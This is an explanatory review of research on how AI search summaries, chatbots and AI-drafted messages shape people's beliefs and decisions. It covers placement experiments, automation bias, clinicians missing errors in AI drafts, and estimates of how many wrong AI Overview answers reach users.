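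The Reuters Institute found some evidence of this kind of selection. Trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, probably because people use a chatbot for news on purpose but often come across news on social media while doing something else. AI Overviews are like social media in this respect, and their viewers include many people who would never have asked an AI. The 53% trust among viewers of summaries and the 44% trust among chatbot users therefore come from differently selected groups, who were also asked different questions.

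The same problem affects claims that assistants earn trust through use. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. Zou, who works at the company Profound, concludes that Claude has to earn trust through use. That may be right, but most people who use Claude chose to, so some of the 35-point gap probably existed before they tried it.

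To find out what placement does to belief, researchers have to decide at random who sees a summary and where.

### Summaries about raw milk and fluoride

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,004 US adults in April 2025. Each person saw a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed the same 12 results for its topic in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

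For about four fifths of the participants, the page also had an AI summary of around 100 words, at the top or in the middle. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write it from the headlines and snippets on the page, mentioning only the benefits or only the harms. Everything in the summary was therefore also in the search results.

Participants then used six-point scales to rate their attitude (for example, whether drinking raw milk is harmful or beneficial), how likely they were to consume the product, and whether they supported a policy on it. The table shows how many points the average answer moved toward the summary's position. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

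| Outcome | Benefits summary vs none | Harms summary vs none | Top vs middle, benefits | Top vs middle, harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38* | 0.40* | 0.15 | 0.26* |
| Intention | 0.15 | 0.35* | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Policy support | 0.06 | 0.34* | −0.03 | 0.10 |

Adding a summary changed all three outcomes when the researchers analyzed the two kinds of summary together. For intentions and policy support, however, only the harms summaries had a clear effect on their own. The difference between the two kinds wasn't statistically significant for any outcome, so the results don't show that warnings persuade people more than praise does.

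Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle, but position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. The estimates imply that a summary moved attitudes by about 0.5 points at the top and about 0.3 in the middle, so much of the effect on attitudes came from having a summary on the page at all.

Position probably matters more in everyday searching than in this experiment. Xu and colleagues told people to browse a static page with no working links, so participants had little reason to leave before they reached the middle. A person using Google may click the first link and never see a summary further down. The experiment is better at measuring how position affects people who see a summary than how it affects the number who see one.

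The experiment also doesn't show that people were persuaded because an AI wrote the text. A page with a benefits summary repeated the benefits, while the comparison page mentioned them once. A one-sided paragraph by a journalist might have been just as persuasive, but the experiment didn't include one. It also didn't test whether the changes last, since people answered right after viewing the page.

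Participants also rated the summary itself. Its position made no detectable difference to how much they trusted it, how useful they found it or how willing they were to switch the feature off. Yet a summary at the top changed their attitudes more than one in the middle. Placement at the top of a search page may make an AI answer look more authoritative, but participants' trust ratings didn't show this.

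### Reading the summary before the reviews

A shopping experiment separated the influence of a summary from the influence of the text that it summarises. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 Americans to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants went through three stages:

1. They saw the product's title, picture and description from Amazon.
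2. They saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves.
3. They saw whichever of the two they had not yet seen.

After every stage, participants rated the product and their likelihood of buying it on five-point scales. The researchers had rewritten real AI summaries from Amazon, making a positive and a negative version of each, so that "easy to use" in one became "difficult to use" in the other. The reviews were also either all favourable or all unfavourable, and they sometimes agreed with the summary and sometimes contradicted it.

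The researchers measured the influence of each source as

influence = (rating after − rating before) × v

where v is +1 if the source was positive and −1 if it was negative. A person who lowers a rating from 4 to 2 after a negative summary therefore gives that summary an influence of 2. A negative result would mean that the person moved in the opposite direction from the source.

AI summaries moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 points on average. The next table shows this shift by order, using the study's estimates for someone whose previous rating was average.

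| AI summary | Seen before the reviews | Seen after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 | 0.62 |
| Positive | 0.30 | 0.16 |

Summaries had more than twice as much influence when people saw them before the reviews. Positive summaries had little effect in either position, perhaps because the seller's description had already given people a good opinion of the product.

The reviews influenced people about equally whether they came first or second, although we might expect any source to have less influence when it comes second, because people know more by then. When the two sources disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Disagreement added about 0.67 points to the influence of the reviews and only 0.08 to that of the summary.

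So people could recover from a misleading first impression if they went on to read the reviews. Everyone in the experiment had to go through all three stages, including the reviews, but Amazon and Google users can stop at the AI summary, which usually comes first. People also open fewer outside websites when Google shows a summary. The usual placement therefore puts the summary where it has the most influence and makes people less likely to read the sources that could change their minds.

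Real summaries are usually more balanced than the ones in this experiment, and real shoppers can look at more than four reviews. People may also think harder when they are spending their own money. But Xu and colleagues, using different topics and a different kind of page, found that a summary had a larger effect when it was at the top, which points in the same direction.

### Influence that people don't notice

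After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the description, the AI summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Participants ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but changes in their ratings indicated that the summary had influenced them more than the reviews in about 27% to 28% of cases. The researchers call this "unrecognized reliance".

Participants' rankings correctly identified the more influential source in about two thirds of cases. When they were wrong, they usually gave the reviews too much credit. They gave the summary too much credit in only about 5% of cases.

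The published percentages aren't fully consistent. The paper reports that the summary influenced participants more than the reviews did in about 28% of all cases. It gives the same figure for cases in which the summary was more influential but participants credited the reviews. Taken literally, this would mean participants never recognized when the summary had influenced them more, even though their rankings tracked its influence to some extent. The total may therefore be higher than reported, in which case people underestimated the summaries' influence by even more.

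Calling the participants mistaken also has a more serious problem. Suppose a negative summary lowers someone's rating from 4 to 2, and negative reviews then leave it at 2. By the study's measure, the summary had an influence of 2 and the reviews had none. But the reviews might have lowered the rating to 2 by themselves, and the person may have kept the low rating only because the reviews confirmed it. That person could reasonably say the reviews were more helpful. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis, so it is better evidence that people's rankings and ratings diverge than that people are unaware of what influenced them.

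Even so, people can easily have low trust in AI summaries and still be influenced by them. One reason is that people answer survey questions about AI summaries in general but read the summaries one at a time. Someone can believe that AI summaries are often wrong and still see nothing wrong with the one about garbage bags. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) describes a survey in which 57% of people who get news from chatbots said they at least sometimes see information there that they think is inaccurate, yet they still get news that way. According to Plainspoke, only 29% of them find it easy to tell what is true, so knowing that errors exist may not help them much with any particular answer.

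A summary can also influence people even if they don't trust it, by determining which facts they think about first. In the raw milk example, someone who has just read four health benefits may read the rest of the page with those in mind. Psychologists call this influence of initial information anchoring. It could explain why a summary at the top changed attitudes more but wasn't trusted more. However, neither experiment tested anchoring against other explanations, such as people paying closer attention to whatever comes first.

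People can't observe what they would have thought without the AI summary. A shopper who reads a negative summary and then some mixed reviews has to guess what shaped their opinion. If they believe people are more reliable than AI, it is natural to guess that the reviews did.

Finally, the people who distrust AI may be partly different from the people it influences. Xu and colleagues found that benefits summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of participants who generally trusted AI, and that harms summaries had more effect on those participants' intentions and policy views. They detected no such difference in how harms summaries affected attitudes. The researchers asked about trust only after participants had seen the page, which could have affected their answers.

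Benefits summaries changed the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the issue more than those of people who knew it well, but harms summaries didn't show the same pattern. People often search because they don't know much about a topic, so benefits summaries could have a larger effect in ordinary use than the average in the experiment.

Many people also read the summaries despite distrusting the industry. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, about six in ten adults had little confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and about as many said they read AI search summaries. At least about one in five adults must therefore belong to both groups.

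### Does Google's name make an answer more believable?

Position is only one part of placement. People may also see an AI Overview as Google's recommendation, as they may with default pension funds. If so, a built-in answer would be more convincing than the same answer in the same place from an unknown company.

Some findings fit this idea. *Trusting the Search* (2024) found that people who trusted Google more also put more trust in the health information they got from it, but found no such link for ChatGPT. Zou found that 60% of people who knew of Gemini but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. They had no recent experience of Gemini, so Google's reputation is a plausible explanation. But both findings are correlations. Someone who is trusting by nature may trust both Google and its health information, without either kind of trust causing the other.

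Trust in individual brands is weaker evidence. Simon and colleagues found that 29% of people trusted ChatGPT, compared with 18% for Gemini and 12% each for Copilot and Meta AI. These gaps are misleading because many people had never heard of the less popular assistants. Among people who had heard of each assistant, about 40% trusted ChatGPT, 38% Copilot, 36% Gemini and 26% Meta AI.

Two built-in assistants, Copilot and Gemini, were about as trusted as ChatGPT. Meta AI was less trusted, even though Meta has built it into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and more people distrusted it than trusted it. If people transfer their opinion of a company to its assistant, building the assistant into a familiar app could reduce trust among people who dislike the company. But the assistants also differ in quality and in what people use them for, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the company's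 name.

The comparison between search answers and Gemini has the same limitation. Half of the people who had recently seen AI search answers trusted them, while about 36% of those who had heard of Gemini trusted it, even though Gemini models write Google's summaries. Perhaps people trust an AI more when it appears as part of a search engine. They could also have been thinking of different tasks, since a search answer often settles a simple factual question. Some had also seen answers from search engines other than Google.

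Two experimental papers come close to this question without answering it. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) proposes that a university's branding makes its chatbot seem more trustworthy, because people regard the university as familiar and unlikely to be pursuing profit. But it compares the university's chatbot with ChatGPT, a different product, so a difference in trust may not come from the branding. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) randomly varied how many functions people saw in an assistant built into a platform. People who saw more functions thought the assistant could do more, but there was little evidence of wider effects. The experiment didn't vary whose assistant it was.

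No published experiment appears to have shown people the same answer in the same position while randomly varying whether it carried the name of the product it appeared in. None appears to have randomly let some people choose their assistant, assigned one to the rest, and compared how much the two groups believed identical answers. The effect on trust of an answer being built in, apart from its position, is therefore unmeasured. It could well be positive for one company and negative for another.

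## Do people accept more errors when advice arrives unasked?

Whether automatic advice helps or harms people depends on how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls reliance appropriate only if people follow helpful advice and reject unhelpful advice. Researchers often report a single number, such as how often people switch from their own answer to the AI's, or how accurate people are with the AI's help. Either number can rise while people accept more wrong advice.

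A hypothetical assistant gives correct advice on 80 of 100 decisions and wrong advice on the other 20. People who reject its advice use their own judgement, which is right half the time. The table compares two invented designs.

| Hypothetical result | Advice on request | Advice shown automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
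| Right decisions in total | 75 | 81 |

When people have to request advice, they get 56 of every 100 decisions right by accepting correct advice, 12 after rejecting correct advice and 7 after rejecting wrong advice. When advice appears automatically, these numbers are 76, 2 and 3. Accuracy rises from 75% to 81%, but people also accept more than twice as many of the assistant's errors.

In general,

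accuracy = p × (a + (1 − a) × h) + (1 − p) × (1 − w) × h

Here p is the share of advice that is correct, a and w are the shares of correct and wrong advice that people accept, and h is how often people are right without advice. If the assistant were right only half the time, people would be right 60% of the time with advice on request and 56% with automatic advice. A more accurate assistant makes automatic advice look better on average, even if people are no better at spotting its mistakes.

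### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without checking it properly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that result. People act on the aid's bad advice (commission), or they overlook a problem because the aid didn't warn them (omission). Parasuraman and Manzey traced the bias to limited attention in a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military. People skip checks most when they have a lot to think about, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026).

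If anchoring, the pull of whatever a person sees first, matters, people should be better at rejecting wrong advice when they have already worked out their own answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after deciding for themselves. But it also cites evidence that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea. Unsolicited advice could therefore lead people to accept fewer errors, at least when they already have an opinion.

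### Making people ask, answer first or wait

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which are meant to make people think before they accept advice. They had to click a button to see the suggestion, commit to an answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds.

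The table shows how well people picked the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance but did not come close to eliminating it. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI still did far better than people using any of the designs.

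Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people with the forcing designs answered correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who got advice at once. The forcing designs seem to have made people reject some good advice along with the bad, though the researchers didn't test this difference directly.

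Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. They compared the designs as a group with immediate advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a "See AI's suggestion" button is enough to reduce overreliance.

People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On a five-point scale, they rated their trust at 3.72 on average with the forcing designs and 3.91 with immediate advice, and their willingness to use the system often at 3.62 and 3.78. Neither difference was statistically significant, but people found the forcing designs significantly more complex. People who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. They may have preferred designs that let them think less, or trusting people may both like AI more and check it less.

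### People usually ask when they can

Experiments with language models have since come closer to separating requested advice from unasked advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

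In one experiment, with 843 people, those with access to the AI had to request its advice. In another, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically. Some participants also gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. The "No AI" column comes from the first experiment.

| Result | No AI | Advice on request | Automatic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no money at stake | 28% | 11% | 7% |
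| Correct, money at stake | 27% | 16% | 14% |
| Declined to answer, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 1% |
| Declined to answer, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 7% |

Advice given on request was almost as harmful as automatic advice, probably because people nearly always asked for it. They requested it for an average of 5.3 of the six questions, or 4.5 when money was at stake.

Accuracy was slightly lower with automatic advice. This might be an effect of placement or of differences between the participants, since Marcoccia and colleagues randomised people within each experiment but not between the two. The advice was also wrong so often that the experiments provide almost no evidence about how readily people accept correct advice.

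Having an AI also made people more confident. In an earlier experiment in the series, with no money at stake, average confidence rose from about 30 without AI to 76 with it. People who feel sure have less reason to look for another source than people who know they are guessing.

The gap between requested and automatic advice could be wider outside the laboratory. These participants had six questions to answer and an AI beside each one, whereas someone glancing at a search page may not care enough to press a button for an answer but may still read one that is already there.

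### Does it help to answer first?

Asking people to commit to an answer should work best if anchoring is the main problem. Recent evidence is mixed, partly because few experiments measure how many errors people accept.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) compared people who had access to a language model early in a task, late, throughout or not at all. When they had enough time, those with late access showed less "myside bias", the habit of favouring arguments for one's own position, than those with no access. When time was short, those with late access showed less of this bias than those with early access. But they also produced fewer arguments (2.6 on average, compared with 3.7), so they had not necessarily thought more about the other side.

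*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants for choosing investments. One recommended funds directly, while the other asked people to write down their own reasoning and then commented on it. The second led to slightly better portfolios but took more mental effort, and the 21 participants split evenly on which they preferred. The study didn't measure whether either assistant made people more likely to accept bad advice.

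Forcing people to think can also fail completely. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence (n = 373), in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The designs worked worst for people low in "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. Both groups got better at picking the right ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong, but only people high in need for cognition clearly improved at the whole task, which also included choosing the best replacement.

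What people are asked to think about may matter as much as when they are asked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested designs for reviewing AI-written plans. The design that focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most without adding mental effort, but users thought a "what if" design was more helpful. Companies that choose designs by user preference could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

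### AI drafts in doctors' inboxes

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes. When a patient sends a message, the software drafts a reply without the clinician asking for one. The clinician can then edit, send or ignore the draft.

In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether doctors catch errors in these drafts. They asked 20 primary-care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts in a simulated inbox, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

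- a misspelled medication name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed the errors in an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without changing a word, so at least a fifth edited each faulty draft but left the error in. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would overestimate how well its doctors check.

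The doctors liked the drafts. Of the 20, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use.

Every doctor in the simulation had a draft, so the results don't show how many errors the drafts caused. The outdated vaccine advice came from the draft, and a doctor writing from scratch might have got it right. The signs of a blood clot were in the patient's message, and a tired doctor could have overlooked them even without AI. To measure the drafts' effect, researchers would need to give the same messages to doctors without drafts.

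Serious errors were also more common in the simulation (22% of drafts) than they may be in practice. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports a study of GPT-4, a model from 2023, in which 7% of drafts were unsafe if left unedited and 58% needed no editing. But Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors may have become less watchful because most of the drafts were fine, and a more reliable assistant could make this worse.

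### Clinicians ignore most of the drafts

Clinicians at work can write their own reply instead of using the AI draft, and they usually do. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including four that Afshar, English, Garcia and Tai-Seale led in working clinics. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) adds activity logs from 75 staff at a New York health system. The table compares these studies.

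| Study | Drafts used | Time and workload |
|---|---|---|
| Afshar | 17.5%, later 35.8% | Not reported |
| English | 12% | Over 90% of nurses thought the drafts improved efficiency |
| Garcia | 20% | No change in reading or writing time, but staff felt less burdened |
| Tai-Seale | Not reported | More time reading, no change in time replying, longer replies |
| New York logs | 19.4% | Replies 6.76% faster, with slightly more steps |

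The increase in Afshar's study came after nurses joined the trial, so it may reflect the change in users more than growing trust. Clinicians in that study used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, far below the 35% to 45% in the simulation, where doctors had to deal with every draft. Clinicians who are free to ignore drafts probably discard many of the bad ones before editing them.

At the GPT-4 rate, 70 of 1,000 drafts would be unsafe. If clinicians used 20% of the unsafe drafts and missed the error in two thirds of those, about nine unsafe replies would reach patients. This rough estimate assumes that clinicians use unsafe drafts as often as safe ones. The clinic studies measured use, time and staff opinions, not how many errors patients received.

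Unasked drafts also add work when nobody uses them. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that never got a reply, which gave staff more to look through. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary-care doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. They based this on a comparison of AI drafts with real replies, which is less direct evidence than the timings from clinics, where drafts didn't consistently save or add time.

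### Writing suggestions change the wording

A suggestion can influence people even if they don't send it as written. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, asked 47 people to write about a short story by O. Henry. Each person did an analytical task and a creative task, with an AI suggestion beside the text box for at least one of them. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task, and a set of key points and a proposed structure for the creative one.

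The researchers scored every response for its similarity to the suggestion, including responses by people who hadn't seen it. This comparison matters because two people writing about the same story will share some words anyway. People who had seen the complete answer wrote responses closer to it in wording and sentiment.

All the suggestions were accurate, so the study measures influence, not acceptance of errors. It also didn't check whether people's opinions of the story had changed, and someone may borrow a phrase for convenience without changing their mind. The study can't show whether complete answers influence people more than outlines do, because each format appeared with only one of the tasks.

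Software can also make it easier to accept suggestions without reading them all. Most commercial AI writing tools let people accept a batch of suggestions at once, according to *Think Before You Accept* (2026). A person who accepts eight edits with one click doesn't decide on each one separately, and some may be wrong.

### Do people learn when to ignore an assistant?

People who see AI answers every day may learn which ones to trust. If so, experiments that last a few minutes would exaggerate the harm. Whether people learn this seems to depend on finding out when an answer was wrong.

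In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 difficult two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. They used the fifth to measure how much people relied on the chatbot.

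Participants quickly learned whether to trust a chatbot, but only when they were told the right answer after each conversation. With this feedback, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without it, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the two chatbots were statistically about equally persuasive.

People also trusted the chatbot from the start. They relied on it heavily in the early conversations, and less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. If everyday use works the same way, an assistant's first error can mislead people who have not yet seen whether it is reliable.

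The questions may have made it unusually hard to learn how far to trust the chatbot. In a pretest, people answered 47% of them correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge to judge the chatbot by. In everyday life, people discover a wrong train time when they get to the station, but they may never discover that a claim about a historical figure was wrong. They may therefore learn to distrust an assistant on timetables and go on believing it about history.

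An assistant's good record can also make people less careful. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people answer questions about short online videos. Some could consult a chat assistant, which gave accurate answers for two rounds and then, for one group, mostly false ones in the third. Among people who hadn't watched the relevant part of the video, accuracy fell to about 20% in that round, 29 to 32 percentage points lower than among similar people without AI. Among those who had watched it, the difference was only 5 to 9 points.

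Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have already been more careful and harder to fool. But confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant's answers were true or false. After two good rounds, participants had no reason to expect a bad one, and they had no sign during the third round that the answers had become false. They had also asked for the answers, which is further evidence that requesting advice doesn't make people check it.

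People with a lot of experience in a field sometimes distrust AI too much, according to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM. They accept fewer errors but also less of the good advice, so a drop in reliance over time doesn't prove that people have learned to tell good advice from bad.

There is little evidence from longer periods. The New York logs cover about eleven months, during which use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% as the health system refined its instructions to the AI. This rise shows that clinicians responded to changes in the drafts, but the logs don't show whether they got better at catching mistakes. To find out, researchers would have to plant harmless errors or audit real ones over months of ordinary use, and measure both acceptance rates each time.

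## How many wrong answers reach people, and how many would they have met anyway?

In experiments on AI advice, researchers usually decide how often the AI is wrong. Outside the laboratory, the number of errors that reach people depends on how many AI answers they see and how often those answers are wrong. Whether those errors leave people worse informed also depends on what they would have read instead.

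### An accuracy test for The New York Times

The best-known accuracy figure comes from Oumi, a start-up that builds tools for checking AI answers. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi asked Google 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of factual questions for testing language models. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Miami Herald's reprint of the Times article, reports that AI Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google used its Gemini 2 model for the most complex questions. The figure rose to 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

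The answers also became harder to check. In October, 37% of the correct answers came with links that didn't fully support them, and by February 56% did. This standard is strict, because a summary fails if even one detail is unsupported, including details the searcher didn't ask about. Oumi reports that only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that its questions don't resemble real searches, and that Oumi used one AI to grade another (detailed in Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*).

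Mistakes in the answer key would make the summaries look less accurate than they are. Google prefers a fact-checked version of the test with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replies that Gemini models score within about 3 percentage points of each other on the two versions. But a 3-point difference would matter here, because the error rate was only 9%.

A stronger objection is that the test questions differ from real searches. OpenAI kept a question only if it had one indisputable answer that wouldn't change over time and an older model, GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, had got it wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that choosing tricky questions raises the failure rate. But the same rules exclude breaking news and questions whose answer depends on a person's circumstances, and summaries may do worse on those. The error rate for everyday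 searches could therefore be above or below 9%, though for simple facts it is probably below.

Oumi checked some of the AI graders' verdicts by hand and found few mistakes, but one of the samples it describes had only 25 summaries. It may also have missed support for some summaries, because it compared each one with the passages that Google's links pointed to, not with the whole page. Oumi sells claim-checking technology, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking.

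Google released Gemini 3.5 in May 2026, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test since. More recent tests of AI Overviews covered propaganda, health and voting, but their questions were too different to show whether the 91% has risen.

### An unsupported claim may still be true

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, used searches that were trending on Google in the United States instead of test questions. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 queries and saved every AI Overview that appeared, along with the pages it cited. They then split the summaries into 98,020 claims and had an AI model compare each claim with the cited pages. When people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, they agreed with 98.

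The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. The table shows the three ways this happened, with an example of each.

| Problem | Share of claims | Example from an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |

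An unsupported claim, one that the cited page doesn't back up, may still be true. None of the pages cited for Coachella mentioned the ticket seller AXS, but AXS could still have been selling tickets. A contradicted claim is more likely to be false, as with Artemis II, whose planned route looped around the Moon without entering orbit. Even then, the cited page could be wrong.

Some of the 11.0% also comes from how the researchers checked claims. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because people were searching for weather forecasts, which had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages. The researchers also didn't collect the text of social media posts and videos. If those posts and videos supported every unsupported claim they could have supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

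A source can also support a claim that is false. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post claiming he had won a hot dog eating championship that did not exist. A day later, Google listed him first among tech journalists known for competitive eating and cited his victory. A reader who checked that answer against its source would have found the same false claim.

Oumi found that about a third of claims lacked support in the sources, three times the rate in the audit by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery. The audit checked claims against whole pages, while Oumi checked them against short passages, which probably explains part of the gap. The questions and the AI graders also differed. Neither figure measures how many claims were false.

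### Tens of millions of wrong answers an hour

The Times article states that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. It starts from the more than 5 trillion searches that Google handles each year:

5 trillion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571 million searches an hour

571 million × 9% ≈ 51 million wrong answers an hour

This would be right only if every search produced an AI Overview. The calculation needs another term:

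wrong answers an hour = 571 million × share of searches with a summary × share of summaries that are wrong

Summaries appeared for 13.7% of queries in the audit and about 42% in Agarwal and Sen's browser experiment. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the difference. In December 2025, the researchers got a summary for 51.5% of 5,000 queries chosen to represent real use, but for only 8.1% of trending queries.

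The 13.7% figure is probably too low for everyday searching because the audit used trending queries. These are often just the name of a team or a celebrity, and about half of those in the audit concerned sport. Only 9.5% of the queries that weren't questions produced a summary, compared with 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The 42% figure is more useful because it comes from what people typed over two ordinary weeks, although they were all Americans and the 5 trillion searches are worldwide.

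The next table shows the number of wrong answers per hour, in millions. The 9% row uses Oumi's result, and the other two rows are hypothetical because nobody has measured the error rate on ordinary searches.

| Share of summaries that are wrong | Summary on 13.7% of searches | On 42% | On every search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 7 | 22 | 51 |
| 3% | 2.3 | 7.2 | 17 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 5.7 |

The Times figure still holds when 42% of searches produce a summary, but only if summaries fail on ordinary searches as often as they did on SimpleQA. *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day* (Chandler, 2026) gives a rival estimate of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. The formula gives the same hourly figure if half of all searches produce a summary and 9% of the summaries are wrong.

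Hourly totals of wrong answers sound enormous partly because so many people use Google. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put the number of people who see AI Overviews at 2.5 billion a month. At 22 million wrong answers an hour, each person would get about six a month on average. If summaries appeared on 13.7% of searches, the average would be two a month.

Even these figures don't measure how many people were misled. Many searchers scroll past the summary, some readers know better, and an error about a museum's opening year rarely matters. But Oumi judged only whether a summary answered the question correctly, so the 9% leaves out false details in otherwise correct answers.

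### What people would have read instead

All these totals include errors that people would have picked up anyway. The number that AI summaries add is

extra wrong beliefs = searches with a summary × (share who end up wrong with it − share who would end up wrong without it)

Suppose nine people in 100 end up with a wrong answer when Google shows a summary. The summary has prevented three errors if 12 would have ended up with a wrong answer from the ordinary results, but it has added five if only four would have. Oumi's test didn't include ordinary search results, so, as The Decoder observes, it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

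The Times article includes one error that the AI summary introduced and one that readers could have met without it. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview stated that there were no credible reports of his death, but a news article about his death appeared directly below the summary. Without the summary, Punwasi would have seen the right information first. Oumi asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and the summary gave 1987 instead of 1986. One of its sources was a Wikipedia page that gave both years, so someone reading that page could have made the same mistake.

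When Agarwal and Sen hid the summaries, people still visited no outside website on 54% of the searches that would have triggered a summary. Some of them presumably read an answer in the text under the links, and others got no answer. For those who got none, believing a wrong summary would be worse, but summaries that are usually correct could help them a good deal.

One way to compare the two kinds of result is by their sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored websites for credibility from 0 (least credible) to 1 (most credible), using a published index that combines expert and public ratings of news sites.

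| Ordinary links included | AI Overview sources | Ordinary links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

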